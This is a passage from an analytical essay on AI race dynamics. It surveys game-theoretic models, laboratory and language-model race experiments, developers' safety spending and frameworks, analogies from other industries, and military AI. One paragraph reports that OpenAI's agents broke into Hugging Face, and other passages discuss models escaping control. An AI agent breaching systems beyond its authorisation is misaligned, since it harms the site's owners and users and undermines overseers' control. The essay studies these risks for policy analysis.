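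Both sides must also believe the danger is real. If Beijing puts the risk at 20 per cent and Washington puts it at 1 per cent, Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma and builds, whatever Beijing promises. The essay also assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome. If the losing side's AI could cause a disaster too, a side might prefer to pause even while its rival builds, because pausing would reduce the danger.

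Finally, losing must be about as bad as winning is good. If losing did a side no harm, both sides would prefer a race to a mutual pause whenever the risk was below about 5 per cent. Game theorists call this a Deadlock. Better inspection wouldn't help, because neither side would want an agreement. In the laboratory study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round taken alone is a Deadlock, and the game becomes a dilemma only because the risk builds up over the whole race.

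Other authors have drawn similar lessons for governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, and the "Manhattan Trap" argument is that a race to build it is self-defeating. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by contrast, finds a prisoner's dilemma between states. In its formula, a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Pausing always reduces this figure if the rival continues, so each state cuts its work on alignment to the minimum. But a disaster doesn't reduce the figure, because the paper assumes that states care more about an immediate defeat than about a future loss of control. The result therefore holds for governments that don't take the danger seriously, the same governments that the August essay predicts will race.

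### When the rival will deploy anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much darker conclusion, that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs *I*, the system is worth *V*, and it works with probability π. In the strictest version the second state gets nothing. The average results are:

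- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)|*D*| − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)|*D*|

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever π*V* is more than *I*, however terrible *D* is.

Suppose the system has a 60 per cent chance of working and is worth 50, deployment costs 10, and each state loses 100 in a disaster. The leader's average result is 30 − 40 − 10, or −20, and the follower's is −40. Because following is worse, a rational state deploys a system that it expects to do more harm than good, even to itself. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from about 17 to 83. If each state loses 200 in a disaster, it runs from about 17 to 150. Tan expects that smaller disasters won't slow the race either, since they don't reduce the reward for winning.

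This is consistent with the August essay, because Tan compares leading with following, while the essay compares building alone with a pause by both sides. The essay's players also build if they expect their rival to. In the example, a mutual pause would give both states 0, which is better than −20. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the first mover's gain. He argues that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his own describes a race in progress, in which the rival accelerates by default. The disagreement is over whether the rival can still be stopped or persuaded, which can't be settled with algebra.

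Tan's model also shows how concern about safety can speed up a race. If a state believes that its own system is more likely to work than its rival's, the advantage of leading increases by the harm a disaster would do, |*D*|, times the difference between the two probabilities. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium". It means that the worse the state thinks a disaster would be, the more it wants to hurry. If the state puts its own chance of success at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50 per cent, a disaster with a harm of 100 adds 10 to the advantage. In the example this cancels the whole downside of deployment, so the state will deploy first however little the system is worth.

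Tan names Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as people who have justified their part in the race this way. A developer that wouldn't mind a rival succeeding might still rush to keep that rival from building a system that fails. If the developer really is safer, there is less danger with it in the lead than with its rival in the lead. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and they can't both be right. Each also makes the other hurry, and in Tan's model the chance that a system works depends on how long its makers spend on safety research.

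Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize with the follower, which in the example removes the suicide region if the follower receives about 44 per cent of what a working system is worth. The second is to make the leader liable for twice |*D*| if there is a failure. No court could collect after an extinction, but Tan argues that the threat of liability would still deter developers, because they can't tell beforehand whether a failure would leave anyone alive to sue.

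### Slowing down while watching a rival

Real developers can change speed when they see what others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can do this at any time. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate, β, with its rival's.

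The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing together at speed *g*. Racing makes each firm's profits grow faster than pacing by (1 − *g*)(α − β). What happens depends on how this compares with the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes during a race. (The hazard can rise as the firms get further ahead of safety knowledge, but Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant rate.)

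If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is more profitable for both firms and an agreement to pace won't last. If the hazard is higher, both firms prefer pacing, and each may stick to it because breaking away would start a race that leaves it worse off. But racing can also persist until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the growth a firm loses by slowing down alone. Above that level, even a firm whose rival always races would gain by using a lead to slow down for a while, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

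With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, where pacing and racing are both possible. A firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up does well if the rival then paces too. If the rival races throughout, the firm earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Even this loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make a firm race if it expects its rival to.

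Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep to the speed of safety research then give up much less growth. This suggests that independent safety organisations could affect a race without stopping anyone, because selfish firms would wait for better safety research at lower levels of danger. The firms in the model don't pay for this research, though, so the model can't show whether they would fund enough of it themselves.

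Secrecy can undermine pacing. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. A firm that secretly races for a period *L* builds up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay between building and deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting METR, an independent tester of frontier models, work inside the company.

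Information makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong's model but makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is and then make a single choice, so a team that learns it is behind cuts corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the expectation of a response discourages the rival from doing so. Information about who is ahead may therefore do harm where nobody has agreed to anything, while information about who is keeping to an agreement is useful, and an inspector usually learns both. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

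### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate and quantify the reasons for racing. In the model, three companies, or labs, share the risk of catastrophe during a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win commercial leadership, and a one-year head start over two equal rivals raises its chance from 33 to 55 per cent.

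Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the takeoff before a lab would accept it. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, *H*, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−*H*). A racing lab accepts the month only if it reduces *H* by at least 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 per cent a month. This hurdle has three parts:

| Reason to refuse a month's delay | Formula | Size, per cent a month |
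| --- | --- | --- |
| Money later is worth less than money now | *r* | 0.25 |
| Rivals receive most of the benefit of the lab's caution | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Delay makes the lab less likely to win the prize | κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.5 |

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan's π is unrelated to Tan's. A common rule that slowed all three labs equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged and count the benefit to all of them. Only the first row would remain, so the labs together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 per cent, about one thirty-third of the reduction a racing lab would require.

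In the main scenario, racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits the labs best, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent. If the prize didn't depend on speed and each lab still decided for itself, they would take 55 months and the chance would be 12 per cent. A common rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would leave the chance at 47 per cent.

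These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to make that the equilibrium. The 7.5 per cent is therefore a residual that nobody has measured. It depends on the labs knowing they are running a 75 per cent risk and racing anyway for the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the hurdle is 1.7 per cent, and the prize has to account for only about 0.95 of that. Labs that think the danger is smaller will race for a smaller prize, so a fast race doesn't by itself show how greedy the labs are.

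The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if all three labs followed it. If a lab cuts back only slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

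Requiring labs to spend more on safety also reduces the risk less than one might expect. Suppose every lab has to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The labs take this computing power from customer services, and take more to raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but with the same safety spending and a common rule on speed it would be 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects that September's White House Accord will not slow the race, because it audits safety but sets no limit on speed.

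The labs would also slow down if each published its capability findings immediately, because none of them could then get ahead. Gan admits that this is an ideal. Real publications come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them.

### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) deals more directly with how firms divide limited money and staff between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and a disaster becomes more likely once one of them succeeds. Gan finds that competition has a similar effect on each lab's incentives. In the main version of his model, the hurdle for a month's delay rises from 5.0 per cent with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. If every additional lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows,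 but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. This is close to Tan's suicide region, with companies in place of states. Dziuda explained in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

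Extra resources always bring the technology sooner. When there are fewer firms than the same critical number, extra resources can also make it safer, because firms can put more into both speed and safety. Limiting access to computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry, though it might help in a crowded one. In the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, which is a more hopeful result than Gan's. In both models, selfish firms have a reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, so a company's call for regulation doesn't prove that it cares about the public.

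### Whose losses count?

These models differ in who is racing and what a disaster costs them.

| Model | Who is racing | What a disaster costs each of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams, which could be firms or states | As much as its own success would have been worth |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Two states or two developers | The same large loss for both |
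| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | States | Nothing, in the formula for their security |
| Tan | States in the model, with firms also in mind | The same large loss for both |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms, and perhaps the United States and China | All future profits, and nothing else |
| Gan | Firms in one country | Everything the firm stood to gain |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms | A loss that falls on every firm, even one that stayed out |

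In all but one of these models, a disaster harms the racers themselves. This assumption fits loss of control better than misuse, where most of the harm falls on outsiders. Even when the racers do suffer, they ignore everyone else's losses when making decisions. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of these losses into account.

The August essay's formula shows how much the outcome can depend on what each party stands to lose. Suppose a company could gain 10 from winning the race, and its shareholders can lose at most 1, the company's current value. If its directors consider only the shareholders' money, they are in a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of disaster exceeds 10/11, or 91 per cent. A government that has the same 10 to gain but values its citizens' lives at 990 is in a stag hunt once the chance exceeds 1 per cent.

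A safety-mission developer that cared about everyone would have an even lower threshold than the government, which is the best theoretical argument for preferring it to an ordinary company. But the threshold determines its choice only if it expects others to hold back. If it expects them to go ahead and believes its own system would be safer, the saviour premium applies, and its concern for everyone gives it more reason to race than an ordinary company has.

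## Does competition reduce safety work in practice?

Most formal models of AI races predict that competition reduces safety work, but their players are hypothetical and perfectly selfish. Evidence about real behaviour comes from laboratory games, the few disclosures and leaks about AI companies' spending, and older industries where economists could measure safety at different levels of competition.

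### A race between volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished the task. Each person played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe work without seeing the other's choice. Safe work moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe work 1.5. Unsafe work also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe work. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

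Only the winner, or both players in a tie, paid for unsafe work. They ran a risk of losing everything they had earned, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe work. Its maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and neither player ever changes course. A player then earns, on average:

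| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Only this player unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Only the rival unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the risk is set at 60 or 90 per cent, two careful players do far better than two careless ones. But a player who is careless in one of the nine rounds still beats a careful rival, and his risk is at most 10 per cent. He earns at least 99 points on average, so being careless once benefits him in every version of the game unless the rival retaliates.

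Before they collected any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would choose unsafe work less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60. The difference turned out to be almost zero. A separate test of how much people liked to gamble didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, after seeing how people had played, and players in it were unsafe somewhat more often. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the statistics contradict it.)

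The word "drives" in the paper's title is too strong for the evidence, which comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. When both players had been careful in the previous round, each extra step that a player was behind raised his odds of choosing unsafe work by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe work themselves, the estimate is reversed, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

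The rival's last move was a better predictor. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds that a player would be unsafe roughly doubled. But this effect was smaller and no longer clearly significant in another of the paper's analyses, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs.

The experiment can't show that competition reduces safety, because every player had a rival and no comparison group faced the same risks alone. The game also left out externalities, since a disaster harmed only the player who caused it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, paid for part of the research.

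### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models on the game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe work 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for one of Google's Gemini models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time. Another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose it 54 per cent of the time, so the developer's identity is a poor guide to how its models play. How the models play is also not evidence of how the developer runs its business.

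It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round had changed the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models may well do better, but nobody ran the same test on them.

The models' choices also depended on the wording of the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, which is consistent with a fear of falling behind. When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking, the pattern reversed, and the model chose unsafe work 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory.

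Neither study provides much evidence about real firms. The volunteers had two minutes to decide alone and could lose only their earnings from one game. A developer's decision passes through engineers, lawyers, directors and investors over months, and a mistake can harm people who never agreed to the risk. The experiments make it plausible that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but they can't show how strong the effect is in an AI company.

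### What developers have spent on safety

Frontier developers don't routinely publish the share of their staff or computing power that goes to safety. In a model of three racing labs, Gan assumes a starting share of 5 per cent of computing power. It also isn't obvious what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company could count that work as either safety or product development.

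The most specific public promise came from OpenAI in July 2023. It set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI much cleverer than people, and pledged that over the next four years it would give this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date. The pledge excluded computing power acquired later, so if OpenAI's total had doubled every year, the pledged amount would have been only 2.5 per cent of it by 2026.

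OpenAI seems not to have kept even that pledge. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Outsiders couldn't have checked at the time whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge, because it didn't publish how it divided its computing power.

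Staff numbers support this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in August 2024 that the number of people working on the safety of very advanced AI at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Some of those who left, including Leike, went on to do similar work at Anthropic, a competitor.

These cases fit the theory that competition takes resources from safety research, but they don't prove it. A monopolist would also have to divide scarce chips between research that might be useful in ten years and a product that people want now. Leike's complaint about products is evidence of commercial pressure, and although rivals surely increased that pressure, they didn't create it.

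Safety spending can also rise during a race. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI responded by introducing new monitoring. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing power. Monitoring existing agents is different from researching how to control future ones, so this doesn't fulfil the 2023 pledge. But OpenAI was willing to accept a large increase in computing power once the danger had become an immediate problem for its own business.

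### Less time for testing

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release, but some testers of the later model o3 had less than a week. People who had worked on the tests blamed competitive pressure.

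OpenAI gives another explanation in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It says that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often with less training, so it wants automated tests that can keep up, with slower expert studies as a supplement. A week of automated testing may find more than a month of testing by hand, so elapsed time is a crude measure of effort. Time matters more for dangers that testers need time to discover, because automated tests cover only what their designers have thought of.

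Testing less often can be an improvement if the tests become more thorough. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, with an earlier assessment required if a model's effective computing power grew fourfold. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed its teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. This reason is sensible, but a company under pressure would also give it, and outsiders would need to see the quality of the tests to judge whether it is the real one.

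### What independent graders found

Two outside organisations have tried to compare developers. The Future of Life Institute's index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five other companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, received some form of D. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded five companies on how they manage risk, giving Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18.

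The two graders rely heavily on what companies publish, so a firm with good documents can outscore one that does good safety work without publicising it. They also disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind does better. Still, both put the two developers with safety missions at the top and xAI well below them, although all these companies compete for the same customers and staff. Competition therefore can't fully explain poor safety work. It could still explain why even the best grades are mediocre, and comparing companies that all face competition can't rule that out.

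### Promises that depend on rivals

The effect of competition is clearer in the developers' own rules. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer built or released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reason is that such a model would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that risk.

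To make such a change, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge it publicly. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer and to share information that supports this claim, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The shorter announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, begins the clause with "we may adjust our requirements", a line that critics singled out, according to Fortune (2025).

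The argument that a company's safeguards matter less when rivals lack them is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival's model will help anyone make a pathogen, a terrorist refused by ChatGPT can use that model instead, so OpenAI's refusal protects fewer people. But a rival's uncontrollable model does not make OpenAI's model any safer. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 9.75 per cent, almost twice the risk from one model.

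Two developers that both kept to OpenAI's conditions couldn't cause each other to lower their safeguards, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. Both could still lower them in response to a third developer with no such rule. If the third developer's safeguards rated 3 on some scale, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 3. If the third developer then dropped to 1, OpenAI could lower its safeguards again, as long as it still judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

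A careless rival can also influence OpenAI's ordinary release decisions in a less conspicuous way. Under the company's framework, its internal safety group is to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. For this step, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that it has lowered its standards.

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company says the previous version committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

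Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports another justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

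Some of the promises in Anthropic's policy are unconditional, but these are weakest for the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against users who want help with known chemical or biological weapons, and expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry on that risk. It has no such expectation for models that could help experts create new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. For AI that could automate the work of a top research team, it recommends that developers have a strong argument that even users backed by leading states couldn't do catastrophic harm with it. Anthropic plans ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development for that stage, but says it can't by itself guarantee that such advanced AI will be safe.

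An appendix sets out when Anthropic's behaviour depends on its competitors:

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
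| There is strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The table does not cover a close race in which one developer is careless. The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in that case, even though it is the one where developers take the fewest precautions in Armstrong's model.

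Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a reasonable strategy for a stag hunt, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor. With four competitors and an independent 80 per cent chance of obtaining that evidence about each, Anthropic would have it for all four only 41 per cent of the time. Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

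Under this clause, OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before relaxing its safeguards. Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful, or far behind. When nobody knows what the rivals are doing, then, only OpenAI's rule favours restraint. But in both cases, the company that wants to release a model also judges the evidence.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader replied that a policy meant to depend on others could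 have said so directly, and that the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was massive.

The reader is right about the main rule, which version 3.0 also describes as applying regardless of what others did. But Anthropic could revise the rule, so it was never as firm as it sounded. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still had an appendix on competitors. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, but its *Path to Astra* shows that it was still applying the framework to a new model on 1 September.

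### Can rivals push safety up?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which one developer shows that a responsible practice is workable and others adopt it. As evidence, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

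The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but points out that job candidates at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which may mislead other companies about what recruits care about. His main objection is that the standard Anthropic sets as the "top" is far too low, and that Anthropic encourages others to join the race towards superintelligence.

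Developers do copy one another's safety practices. OpenAI's framework says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. But a report burdens a developer far less than a six-month delay. Similarly, Anthropic's appendix promises to copy a single competitor's safeguards only if they burden Anthropic no more than the competitor. A race to the top is therefore most plausible for practices that don't slow the leader down. For more burdensome practices, OpenAI has called for shared safety rules so that careful companies don't suffer commercially, as RBC-Ukraine reported in late 2026.

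### Nuclear plants, airlines and emissions tests

Economists have had better data in other industries, and their results are mixed. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman studied American nuclear power stations around the time many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices, and some officials feared the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared the reactors before and after their sale with reactors that weren't sold, using records such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation exposure. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants also produced more electricity.

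The likely reason is that a nuclear plant is expensive to build and cheap to run, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a lot of money whenever a fault stops it. Preventing faults therefore improved both safety and output. The states had freed only the price of power, so the federal nuclear regulator still inspected the plants and could shut them down. Meltdowns, unlike fires and shutdowns, are too rare to count, so Hausman's results can't rule out that the new owners reduced everyday faults but slightly increased the chance of a catastrophe.

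In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, especially the smaller ones. If competition reduces profits, it could make flying more dangerous. Yet accident rates in the United States kept falling after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes. Competition may have had no harmful effect, or better aircraft and air traffic control may have prevented more accidents than it caused.

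*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and three co-authors, found the clearest harm from competition. New York State required car owners to have their cars' emissions tested at private garages, and the study covered 28 million tests at more than 11,000 of them. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed. Because the state capped the price of a test, garages competed by being lenient rather than by cutting prices.

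These findings may differ because of who bears the losses from poor safety, and when. A nuclear plant's owner loses money when the plant shuts down. An airline saves money immediately by cutting maintenance, but any resulting losses may come much later. In vehicle emissions testing, the customer wants the car to pass and the neighbours breathe the fumes, so competition rewards garages for passing cars that should fail.

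AI has versions of all three. Customers will leave a developer whose software deletes their files, so competition should reduce that fault. A developer short of money may put off work on dangers that are years away. A user who wants help with a cyberattack prefers the model that refuses least, and the victim isn't a customer. Like the garage, an auditor that a developer chooses and pays can lose business by failing the model. But none of the industries studied had a prize for reaching a capability first, so the studies may understate the effect of competition in an AI race.

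### Separating competition from haste, size and management

Even if better records showed that a developer had halved the testing time for its models after a new rival appeared, competition might not be the cause. The developer might have been running out of money, or have promised investors a release by a certain date. Researchers could compare releases that followed a rival's surprise launch, such as DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, with releases that had to meet some other deadline. If testing time fell equally in both groups, the problem would be time pressure of any kind, and weaker competition would remove only some of it.

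Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The earlier schedule had evidently left a lot of security work undone, but this doesn't show how much of that schedule was a response to rivals.

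Both the number of safety researchers and their share of the workforce can mislead. A company that grows from 500 employees to 2,000 and from 50 safety researchers to 100 has doubled its safety staff but halved their share, from 10 to 5 per cent. Which figure matters depends on the work, since one team can write a test that serves every model, but monitoring has to grow with the number of agents. Rose's findings on small airlines suggest that researchers should also compare developers of similar size, or they may mistake the weakness of small firms for an effect of competition.

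The effect of management is the hardest to separate from that of competition. The reactors Hausman studied changed owners and began selling at market prices at the same time, so better managers could explain some of the improvement. A better comparison would follow plants that kept their managers while their market changed. For AI companies, researchers could follow one developer through a change of leadership while its competitors stayed the same, and compare it with other developers over the same months. Sutskever and Leike's departure from OpenAI would have been a useful case if outsiders had known their team's computing budget before and after.

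Measuring whether competition reduces safety work requires knowing how many staff, how much computing power and how many days developers devote to testing each model, and when managers refused requests for more. Developers don't yet publish these figures on a common basis. METR could collect them at Anthropic, which agreed in October 2026 to let it assess the company's models and safety practices. Even with these figures, researchers could measure only the effect of more or less competition, not the effect of having none, because every frontier developer has rivals.

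## Do military interests restrain dangerous AI or speed it up?

Armed forces have at least as strong a reason as companies to get AI quickly, because a country that loses an arms race may lose a war, whereas a company risks money. But they also have a reason for caution that most software companies lack, because their own people are often nearby when a weapon goes wrong.

### Weapons that obey

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot could pick out and engage targets with little human help, and it mistook the friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes both accidents in *Army of None* (2018) and writes that commanders restricted the batteries after the first. The restrictions didn't prevent the second accident,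 but the US Army took the problem seriously without being lobbied to do so.

The same interest in controllable weapons helps explain why the Pentagon wrote rules for autonomous ones in 2012, though no treaty required it to. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

But a commander who wants an obedient AI system has less reason to look for mistakes that kill foreign civilians. He also cannot learn from exercises alone how the system will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

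### Would a well-informed state race to superintelligence?

The stakes are higher if AI could decide a war by itself. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions behind such a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions imply three dangers, which make racing self-defeating.

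- **War.** A system that could cancel out China's or Russia's nuclear deterrent would threaten their survival, so they would have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before it was finished. They might think they could keep a cyberattack or a conventional strike from turning into nuclear war.
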